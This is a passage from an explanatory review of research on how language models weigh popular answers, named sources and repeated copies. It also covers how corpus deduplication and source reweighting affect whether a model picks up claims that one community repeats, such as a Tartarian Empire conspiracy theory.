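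The abstract reports that models in the trap "choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time". That figure matches one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one dataset. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every wrong answer in the trap is more popular than the right one. Random guessing would choose a popular wrong answer 75% of the time.

The paper's main measure of bias has the same flaw. It is the correlation between whether a model is right and how popular its chosen option is, and it averages about −0.88 in the trap. It would be strongly negative for any model that sometimes made mistakes, whatever caused them, because each mistake there means choosing a more popular option.

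Accuracy is a better test. If popular options attract models, accuracy should fall in the trap:

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Average of 22 open models | 42.5% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The average covers all four datasets, and the other rows cover 874 questions from one of them. The open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, did no worse in the trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong answers are sometimes off-topic and so easy to rule out. This could have hidden a real pull towards popular options, in which case we can't tell from accuracy how strong the pull was.

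They also point out that about 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. This doesn't show that popularity caused those errors, because answers changed about as often in the other direction. Averaged over the four datasets, about 16% of answers were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse version. Since accuracy was slightly higher in the trap, about 17% must have been right in the trap and wrong in the reverse version. Changing the wrong options seems to have changed which questions the models got right without lowering their overall accuracy.

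The larger commercial models give the clearest evidence for an effect. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both did slightly better than baseline when the wrong options were obscure. The reasoning model o1-mini fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. With 874 questions, differences of this size are unlikely to be noise. It isn't clear why these models lost accuracy and the open ones didn't. The test used only the options these models chose, not token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether they were also more confident in popular answers.

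The open models did supply probabilities. In the trap, their average confidence didn't rise with the popularity of the option they chose. It was 0.53 for options of low popularity, 0.57 for medium and 0.52 for high. Accuracy for these choices was 46%, 57% and 3.5%. Abdallah and colleagues read the 3.5% as a collapse in calibration for popular answers. But they scored popularity relative to the most popular option in each question, and in the trap the correct answer is always the least popular, so a highly popular choice could hardly ever be right. Grouping answers by popularity is therefore close to grouping them by whether they are wrong.

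Another version of the questions avoids most of these problems. The correct choice is "None of the above", and the three wrong options are one popular name and two obscure ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the correct option 11%, which leaves about 27% for each obscure name. This suggests a modest preference for the popular name.

The trap results hint at a stronger preference, but they are hard to trust. If DeepSeek-V2-Lite had spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would have picked one of the two most popular about 46% of the time, whereas the paper reports 66%. The paper also gives separate results for the 258 questions that this model could answer without seeing any options. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 481 choices of the two most popular wrong options but only about 452 errors. Each of those choices is an error, so at least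 one of the published figures must be wrong.

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. It raises average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least popular option would score 100% there. In the baseline version, where popularity predicts the answer less reliably, it raises accuracy by 7.2 points.

### Sources named in the prompt

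Other researchers tell a model who made a claim and measure how much the name matters. These experiments come closer to the idea of a community, though the model reads the source's name in its prompt instead of learning from the source's text.

*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, places and products. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers first recorded the probability of each answer with no sources, then added invented ones: a government registry, a local newspaper, a named person or a social media account. For a table A, the preference for its source is

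preference = P(A | both sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Governments ranked first overall and newspapers second. All 13 models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

The researchers then put one government table against a claim from social media and gave the social media claim extra support in three ways:

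| Support for the social media claim | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Printing the table twice reversed the preference for the government, even when both copies came from the same account. Naming a second account without repeating the table made little difference. The second account should have mattered more than the second copy, because only another account could have gathered its own information. Nguyen's newspaper reader also mistakes repetition for further evidence.

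Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning was more effective. Gemma-3-4B was trained to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice, and was also told to consider its sources. In a comparison between a government and an unnamed source, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to about 9.6. The model's preference for the government when nothing was repeated also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

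These experiments used invented facts so that a model's existing knowledge couldn't interfere. The models also had to choose an answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the prompts showed which table was right.

### Judging a source and using the judgement

*Whose Facts Win?* compares broad types of source, such as governments and social media accounts. Telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one is harder. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 132 real sites. The researchers asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a named site had given a particular answer, which was the true figure multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked the question again. Over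 nearly 670,000 trials, they compared the size of each change in the model's answer with the site's reliability, based on a composite of several published ratings.

A site's reliability made almost no difference. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with reliability overall and 0.07 with the site's popularity. When the same claim came from two sites of different reliability, the more reliable one caused the larger change in only 51% or 52% of comparisons. Larger and newer models were no better at giving more weight to reliable sites, but they were better at resisting false claims. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

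A model can give a source the wrong weight because it misjudges the source's reliability or because it doesn't use a correct judgement. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site's reliability before reconsidering their answers. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so they were partly accurate but wrong for many sites. How much a model changed its answer correlated at 0.46 with its own rating and at 0.09 with the published rating. The models therefore fell well short of following their own ratings, even though they had just given them.

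The researchers compare the 0.46 with a ceiling of 1, which is too strict. A model that already knows the answer shouldn't change it for any site, however reliable, and the size of a change depends on how far the claim is from the model's first answer. Still, asking for a rating first increased the role of reliability, though from a very low starting point. A model may therefore have useful information about its sources that it doesn't use without a reminder.

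Published ratings of news outlets aren't a perfect standard either. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studies how models that process images and text judge eight news outlets, treats a model's agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check as a match with one professional standard, not as proof that an outlet is trustworthy.

The wording of a claim can also change which source a model treats as more credible. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models deliberately meaningless statements and attributed each one to a physicist or a spiritual leader. Each model answered both as itself and in the role of a survey respondent, giving 12 sets of results. When the statements used New Age language, the spiritual leader was more credible to the models in ten of the 12 sets, whereas people who had rated the same statements trusted the scientist more. When Guan kept the sentence structure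 but replaced the New Age terms with physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", the physicist was more credible in ten of the 12.

This resembles the wording effect, except that the vocabulary changed who seemed qualified to speak. The statements were equally empty in both versions. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the result may not hold for other phrasings.

In another of Guan's experiments, two villagers forecast a river's level. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10, and all six models gave more credence to the better forecaster's new forecasts. Five also gave more credence to that forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as goat pens causing a fever, but almost no extra credence to claims about spirits. A community that is accurate about street addresses may therefore gain little credibility for an outlandish claim, at least when the community's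 record appears in the model's prompt. In the fine-tuning experiments on source reliability, trust spread to new claims, but these were of the same kind as those that had established the source's record.

Who wrote a comment should not affect a rating of its logic. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. The labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI system or both, and some participants saw no label. People gave comments with faulty logic an average of 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written and 2.40 when they had no label. The models' ratings barely changed with the label, and their confidence stayed nearly steady, at about 4.0 to 4.7 out of 5 depending on the model.

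The models were right to ignore these labels, because a reader can judge an argument's logic from its text alone. A reader can't judge a claim about who built a palace that way, so the source is often the best available clue. The stable ratings are therefore compatible with the large effects in *Whose Facts Win?*, where the sources were the only way to choose between two equally plausible facts. The ratings also don't show how a model would respond to the name of a forum or newspaper, since the labels didn't identify the author's group.

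### Tracing stated confidence to training text

None of these experiments shows which training text made a model confident. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, developed a method, TracVC, to estimate this. It requires access to a model's training data, so they used it mainly on the OLMo models, whose training data is public.

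In this method, the model answers a question and then gives the probability that its answer is correct. A search program finds the ten training texts that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer, and the ten that best match the request for a probability and the model's reply. Texts in the second set contain words such as "confidence" but may have nothing to do with the subject of the question.

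TracVC then estimates the influence of each text from gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which training on a piece of text would push a model's parameters. If g(d) is the gradient for a training text d, and g(r) is the gradient for the full exchange, including the question, the answer and the stated confidence, then

influence of d = (g(d) · g(r)) / (|g(d)| × |g(r)|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A high value means that training on d would change the model in much the same way as training on the exchange, so d probably made that exchange more likely.

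For each question, the researchers compare all 100 pairs made up of one text about the subject and one about confidence. They divide the number of pairs in which the text about the subject has more influence by the number in which the text about confidence does. They added up these counts over five sets of questions:

| Model | Ratio | Share of pairs won by text about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
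| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

General text about confidence influenced OLMo2-13B more often than text about the question did. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. If so, a model's stated confidence in a Tartarian claim could come partly from text in which people express certainty about other things, and the amount of Tartarian text would matter less than the hypothesis implies.

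The evidence for this is still limited. The search finds texts that share words with the exchange, so it can miss relevant texts that use different words, and 20 texts are a tiny sample of a corpus. The method also estimates influence without retraining the model to check. Xia and colleagues report that their ratios hardly change when they leave the stated confidence out of the calculation (0.75 instead of 0.78 for OLMo2-13B), and they take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could equally mean that the method mostly measures influence on the exchange in general, not on the stated confidence.

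A high ratio wouldn't rule out an echo chamber either, because the influential texts about the fair's palaces might all be posts from the Tartaria forum, which TracVC would count as relevant content. Researchers could adapt the method by grouping texts on the subject by community and comparing each group's influence. This would show whether a few independent reports or many similar posts had more effect on the model's stated confidence.

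### Grouping questions by community

Popularity and source labels are only stand-ins for what the hypothesis concerns, which is whether one community wrote most of the text about a topic. A popular film director can be discussed by many unconnected writers, and a claim that is rare on the web can be universal within one forum. Naming a source in a prompt gives a model information that it usually has to infer from ordinary training text. None of these studies groups its questions by the community that wrote most of the text about them, though other studies may have.

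To run such a test, researchers would need a model with a public training corpus that includes each document's web address. For each question, they would find the documents that give an answer and use the link graph to assign them to communities. They would then record what share came from the largest community and estimate how many were independent reports. This last step is the hardest, because two writers can agree without copying each other.

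The researchers could then compare questions that have similar numbers of documents and independent reports but differ in how much one community dominates the text. If confidence follows evidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy should be about the same however much one community dominates. The model should be more overconfident where one community dominates if its confidence follows that community's text. The researchers would ask each question in neutral language and again in the community's terms. They would also measure confidence in more than one way, because they would miss an error that the model repeats every time if they only checked whether its sampled answers agree.

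The researchers would also need to separate reliable communities from unreliable ones. Specialists in medieval coinage dominate the text about their subject as Tartarians do theirs, and the specialists' correct answers could cancel out the Tartarians' errors, just as the results on the 800 questions masked those on the other 200. The researchers could sort communities by their accuracy on a different set of questions, or by independent ratings of their websites. If they sorted them by accuracy on the test questions, they would be using the answers to define the groups.

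## Copied claims and what deduplication removes

When one community writes most of the text about a topic, much of that text may be copied. Developers routinely delete copies from training data, so they may already be removing part of an echo chamber's influence without trying to. How much they should remove depends on how much evidence each repeated report adds.

### How much a repeated report is worth

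Copies of a report add no evidence, as in the earlier example of five reports. If a claim starts at even odds and each independent report triples them, one report raises the claim's probability to 0.75. Three independent reports raise it to 0.96 (odds of 27 to 1), while three copies of the same report leave it at 0.75.

Many reports are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds such a case to Wittgenstein's newspaper example. Two different newspapers that both relied on one wire report give a reader more evidence than two copies of the same newspaper, but less than two newspapers that used their own reporters.

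Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases in which they could calculate exactly how much such reports should count. A source observes whether something is true, and three reports pass on the observation, sometimes with errors. Each report is right 65% of the time. The value of three agreeing reports depends on how strongly their errors go together:

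| Correlation between reports | Value in independent reports | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the value of the second and third reports.

Separate observations by the same person can also depend on each other. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives a rule for a source whose reliability is uncertain. Suppose reliability averages 75% but could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, with higher values more likely (a Beta(3,1) distribution). One report from this source still triples the odds. From even odds, three separate observations raise them to 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91, instead of 27 to 1, because if the source is unreliable, all three are suspect. Reports that repeat one of these observations add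 nothing.

Under the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to combining clinical studies, medical reviewers should link all the publications from one trial and keep the useful information from each. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models gave too much credit to multiple publications from the same trial, even when they recognised the shared origin.

### Copies in the news and how models count them

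*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in a random sample of 200,000 English CC-News articles, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. The paper's program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most groups of copies, which the paper calls chains, involved only two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten.

They labelled 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match. Both articles came from the same news agency story in 52 pairs, from papers with the same owner in 40, and from syndicated content in 22. Nine more pairs involved press releases or republished articles. The other 27 were errors, in which unrelated pages shared text such as a login notice. Removing such text first raised the share of correct matches to 97% and left the 18.9% figure unchanged. The true rate of copying is probably higher,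 because the sample held only about 28% of the corpus and so left out many copies.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They invented people, made up false claims about where they were born and similar details, and showed four models short reports of each claim from invented outlets. The models had to answer "True" or "False". The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

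| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

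The mistake here is to accept more claims after reading copies that add no information. Accepting a claim isn't a mistake in itself, since the models had no prior information about the invented people and accepted true and false claims about them at nearly the same rates. The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, made the mistake on a large scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any claim after a single report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance.

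Forcing a yes-or-no answer didn't create the effect. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for 68% of claims after one report and 4% after three copies.

Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted no claims when all three copies came from one outlet. In *Whose Facts Win?*, by contrast, repetition from one account was enough to reverse a model's preference between sources. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain this drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

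*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that one or two documents changed the answers of Llama 3.1 70B only if their content was distinct. As the number of documents grew, paraphrases of the same evidence became more persuasive.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly to notes about where the reports came from, but it didn't use them to count sources. If three copies are worth one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims when given the note. It accepted none, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. A false note that the copies were independent did not make it accept more claims. It apparently treated any mention of a shared source as a reason to reject the claim, which would keep it from accepting copied lies but also lead it to reject true stories from a single news agency.

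Newer models can do much better when the prompt gives them the numbers. Shao and colleagues told four models how reliable and how closely related the reports were, then asked for a probability. They also tried adding an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, almost exactly the error of the counting rule itself. Their answers without the instruction must therefore have been close to perfect. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction reduced the error when the reports were exact copies and increased it when they were independent. A rule that treats every shared source as a single report can therefore make accurate answers worse.

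All these models received the reports side by side in a prompt, usually with the outlets' names. In pretraining, a model processes copies at different times, among billions of other documents, and often without any sign of who published them. The results therefore don't show how strongly copies affect what a model learns. However, in the continued pretraining experiments by Churina and colleagues, models came close to reproducing the proportions of true and false text they were trained on.

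### How deduplication finds copies

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical text from a corpus. In its simplest form, a program calculates a short code, or hash, from each document and deletes all but one of the documents with the same code. This method misses copies that differ by even one comma.

Exact substring matching finds passages that two documents share word for word, even if the rest of each document differs. The program joins all the documents into one long string, takes the text that begins at each position, and sorts these pieces alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Pieces that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do here, so the program only has to compare neighbours. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021)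 used this method to remove repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. On a forum, it could delete a long quotation in a reply and leave the rest of the reply.

MinHash finds whole documents that are nearly the same. Take a post with the sentence "the Tartarian Empire built the palaces before the mud flood", and a copy that ends with "the great flood". The program splits each into overlapping sequences, here of three words, and compares the two sets by their Jaccard similarity:

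Jaccard similarity = sequences in both / sequences in either

The sentences share six sequences out of ten, so their similarity is 0.6. Comparing every pair of documents this way would take too long for a web corpus. MinHash estimates the similarity by giving each sequence a random-looking number and keeping only the lowest number for each document. With two sets of invented numbers, it works like this:

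| Sequence | Original | Copy | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Tartarian Empire | Yes | Yes | 62 | 35 |
| Tartarian Empire built | Yes | Yes | 17 | 80 |
| Empire built the | Yes | Yes | 88 | 41 |
| built the palaces | Yes | Yes | 45 | 93 |
| the palaces before | Yes | Yes | 71 | 26 |
| palaces before the | Yes | Yes | 30 | 58 |
| before the mud | Yes | No | 54 | 12 |
| the mud flood | Yes | No | 93 | 67 |
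| before the great | No | Yes | 26 | 74 |
| the great flood | No | Yes | 79 | 49 |

With the first set of numbers, the lowest is 17 for both sentences, so they match. With the second, the lowest is 12 for the original and 26 for the copy, so they don't match. Two documents match whenever the lowest number across both belongs to a sequence they share. For these two sentences, the chance is 6 in 10, which is their Jaccard similarity. Over many sets of numbers, the share of matches estimates the similarity well.

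To avoid comparing every pair, the program divides these lowest numbers into r groups of b and looks only at documents that agree on a whole group. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a corpus of mathematical web pages, gives the probability that two documents with similarity S will do so:

P = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r

Nemotron's developers used 20 groups of 13, while *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, used 14 groups of 8. The FineWeb2 settings would detect a pair with a similarity of 0.6 about 21% of the time, and a pair with a similarity of 0.9 more than 99.9% of the time. The Nemotron settings would detect the pair with a similarity of 0.6 only 3% of the time. Whether a text counts as a copy therefore depends partly on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

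Neither method detects a reworded claim. "Tartarians raised those halls long before mud buried everything" shares no three-word sequence with the original post, so their similarity is zero.

Embeddings could catch reworded copies. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the deduplication program removes texts whose lists are too close. But independent reports of the same event also have similar meanings. Metales and colleagues found that the median similarity to an original article was 0.89 to 0.98 for reworded copies and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports, depending on the embedding model. A threshold low enough to catch most of the copies would also delete some independent confirmations.

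*FOLD* (2026) describes methods based on overlapping wording as the dominant way to clean text corpora. Some tools for smaller datasets do use embeddings. One example is *CuratorKIT* (2026), which prepares data for post-training.

### Removing copies before a model learns from them

Metales and colleagues also tested whether identifying copied reports could protect a model that keeps learning from the news. In their simulation, a judge model read the reports of each claim and decided whether a smaller "student" model should train on that claim. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten copies. The judge read either every report or only the earliest one in each chain of copies.

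Showing one report per chain reduced the share of copied lies that each of the four judges accepted by between 10 and 24 percentage points. The share fell from 57% to 33% for phi4 and from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges also accepted fewer true claims, by at most 4.2 points on average. The benefit was limited because the text detector, a version of MinHash, caught only 92% of lightly edited copies. With ten copies, it had a 57% chance of missing at least one, and the judge would then see two apparent sources.

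Three language models each rewrote 200 articles "the way a different newspaper would", and the text detector matched none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test that classifies a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, figures and quotations are new. This test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

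They then ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. These are the shares of lies that two judges accepted:

| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim or edited copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
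| Two outlets that coordinated | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The result for verbatim copies is too favourable, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those chains. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

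The names-and-numbers test was much worse at recognising text reused by people. Journalists who rewrite an agency story or a press release usually add a few new names or figures, and the test caught only 17% of these rewrites. It would probably also miss stories that members of an echo chamber retell with their own additions.

The student model learned 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it accepted each lie only once. But it also kept training on earlier claims from a store of accepted ones, so even a lie it accepted once could still appear several times in its training. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that repetition hardly matters in training.

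### Does deduplication improve a corpus?

Developers originally adopted stronger deduplication mainly to save computing power and to stop models from reciting their training data. Lee and colleagues found that 3.0% of the documents in C4 and 13.6% of those in a news corpus were near-duplicates, even though the creators of both had already removed some copies. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared in C4 more than 61,000 times. The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original and deduplicated versions of C4. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens a model generated belonged to long passages copied from the corpus, compared with less than 0.2% for models trained on deduplicated data. These models also predicted new text about as well as the one trained on the original data, or better.

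A model that has stopped reciting a Tartarian post could still believe it, so we can learn little about beliefs from these results. Lee and colleagues also warn that deduplication might remove the line crediting an author and keep the claim, because such lines are often the same in many documents.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more recent process. The developers began with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced this to 9.8 billion. They then deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as page headers, which left 9.7 billion documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process, which uses hashes, then MinHash, and then compares each suspected pair more closely. Beam's developers accept that this will delete some documents that aren't copies.

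These methods also determine which version is kept. The Olmo developers keep the most recently crawled one, and the Beam developers rank documents by source and quality. Neither rule identifies the original, so a recent repost on a conspiracy site could replace the newspaper article it copied.

Later, the Olmo developers add repetition back by giving each document a quality score and repeating the top-scoring 5% up to seven times. The score doesn't measure truth, so a well-written article about the Tartarian Empire might appear in the corpus several times.

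Model developers have good reasons to limit repetition. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, 2026) trained small models on data in which repeated documents made up 10% of the tokens. In the worst case, with 344 million parameters and 100 or more repeats of each document, the model did only as well as one trained on fresh text using 67% as much computation. Repeating a large set of documents a few times, or a tiny set thousands of times, usually did less harm.

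More deduplication isn't always better, however. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on different selections from a filtered web corpus. Their average scores on 22 tests were:

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random documents | 44.4 |
| Deduplicate first, then choose at random | 41.7 |
| Keep whole groups of duplicates | 34.1 |
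| Keep one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 |

Random selection is more likely to include a document if it has many copies. It beat selection after deduplication, which suggests that frequently copied documents in this corpus tended to be better. The number of copies was therefore useful for choosing documents, but training on the copies themselves gave the worst result.

The most copied text on the web is not necessarily the best. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports that very large groups of duplicates usually consist of advertisements, licence templates and similar material. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues found the same for heavily repeated passages. Passages that occurred only a few times included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted text.

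Wang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, compared several treatments of FineWeb-Edu by training a model with 30 billion parameters on each result:

| Treatment | Average of eight tests | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 51.5 | 27.7 |
| MinHash, then exact substring matching | 52.8 | 28.7 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 52.1 | 24.3 |
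| MinHash, then more copies of rare or short passages | 52.9 | 28.1 |

The model did worst on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, when the researchers kept only one copy of each repeated passage. The averages are close, though, and the difference was much smaller on another test of factual knowledge. Keeping some repetition may help a model remember facts, but this one comparison is weak evidence for it.

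These studies measure general performance. None of them tests whether deduplication makes a model less likely to believe a false claim that one community repeats, or less confident in it.

Some evidence suggests that small numbers of verbatim copies don't matter much. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exactly how often 747 sentences from six novels appeared in the training data of two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. If copies matter, the family trained on more copies of a sentence should predict it better. Within each novel, the correlation between copies and difficulty of prediction was only −0.08 (−1 would be a perfect relation) in models of about 7 billion parameters. The effect became strong only above about 1,000 copies, and those sentences were so famous that other causes could explain it.

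By contrast, in an earlier OLMo model, the number of times a fact appeared predicted very well whether the model could recall it. The two results may differ because people state a well-known fact in many ways, while Nik Khah counted identical sentences. If varied wording helps a model learn a fact, the identical copies that deduplication removes matter less than the reworded ones it leaves.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, give another reason to worry about reworded copies. They measured how training on each of 1,000 web texts would change a model's parameters, then did the same for altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, a text and its translation pushed the parameters in unrelated directions. In stronger models, the directions were more alike, so a translation acted more like a second copy. The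 researchers didn't test paraphrases or train large models on such data, but the same would probably apply to a claim reworded in English.

### More text from community B

In the two-community example, 900 documents from community A and 100 from community B gave the true answer about the palaces a probability of 0.865. Now suppose B writes 1,000 documents about the palaces, and 10% of them still give the true answer. The probability falls to (855 + 100) / 1,900, or 0.50. How far deduplication can undo this depends on how many of the 900 extra texts it recognises as copies:

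| Extra texts removed | B's remaining texts | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Half | 550 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 190 | 0.80 |
| All | 100 | 0.865 |

MinHash will remove nearly all the extra texts if the members of B copy and paste, but it may remove none if they retell the story in their own words.

Deduplication can also make the answer worse. Suppose A's 900 documents are newspaper articles that reprint 300 reports word for word, while B's 1,000 are reworded forum posts. A program that removed only verbatim copies would leave 300 documents from A and all 1,000 from B, and the probability of the true answer would drop from 0.50 to 0.30. The example is plausible because news agencies distribute their stories for outlets to reprint, though no study cited here compares how forums and newspapers copy.

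Independent evidence can also look duplicated when it is written from a template. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates were automatically generated pages, identical except for details such as names and dates. Wang and colleagues replace dates, prices and other figures with placeholders before they look for repeated text. If hundreds of weather stations reported different temperatures in the same standard paragraph, this method would treat the paragraphs as copies and could delete most of them, even though each contained a separate measurement. Ordinary news articles are less at risk. In the test on real articles, the text detector wrongly merged none of 1,038 independent chains, and it wrongly merged 12 when the names-and-numbers test was added.

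People who coordinate without copying are harder to detect. The table of accepted lies shows almost no improvement when two outlets agreed on a false claim and each wrote its own report, because there was no copy to remove. Forum members needn't even coordinate, because a forum attracts people who already agree, and deduplication keeps all their original posts. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at agency credits, ownership and publication times, as journalists do, but developers usually discard much of that information when they prepare a corpus.

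Finally, deleting copies removes the record of how widely a claim spread. That record would help a model answer a question about how popular the Tartaria theory is, though it is weak evidence about who built the palaces. FineWeb2 keeps some of this information by using the size of each group of duplicates to decide how often to repeat the surviving document. A developer could instead store the number of copies and the names of the sites that published them, without training the model on the same text again.

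## Reweighting sources and labelling them

Deduplication changes how many times a text appears in a corpus. A developer can also change how often training draws on each source, or label each text with its source.

To reweight sources, developers divide a corpus into domains, such as websites, topics or whole collections like Wikipedia. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a data mixture as a list of weights, one for each domain, that add up to one. A domain with a weight of 0.1 supplies a tenth of the training text, whatever its share of the web.

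If the domains were communities, the weights would set each community's share in the two-community example, where community A has 900 documents and community B has 100. Each number in the table is the probability of the true answer. In the first two columns of results, B is wrong about the palaces. In the last two, B's members are the coin specialists, who are right when most other writers are wrong.

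| B's weight | Palaces, neutral prompt | Palaces, one of B's phrases | Coin, neutral prompt | Coin, one of B's phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.865 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.905 | 0.42 | 0.095 | 0.58 |
| A tenth | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Removed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Halving B's weight helps a little on the neutral question about the palaces, but when the prompt contains one of B's phrases, the Tartarian answer still leads with a probability of 0.58. This is because the phrase is 30 times as common in B's documents as in A's, which far outweighs the halving. The developer would have to cut B to about a third of its original weight for the true answer to lead, and to about 1% if the prompt contained two of B's phrases.

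Removing B fixes the answer about the palaces however the question is worded, but it also leaves almost no chance of a right answer about the coin. Real communities are usually right about some things and wrong about others, and a single weight affects both.

Some common rules would move the weights in the wrong direction. Developers of multilingual models often use temperature sampling to give small languages more of the training text. If p is a domain's natural share, then

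new weight = p^(1/T) / sum over all domains of p^(1/T)

A T of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and higher values bring them closer together. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues lists a T of 3.33 for the multilingual models XLM-R and mT5. With that value, B's weight would rise from 10% to 34%, and the probability of the true answer about the palaces would fall to 0.66. Raising the weight of small sources helps speakers of small languages, but it would also help the Tartaria forum.

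### How developers choose the weights

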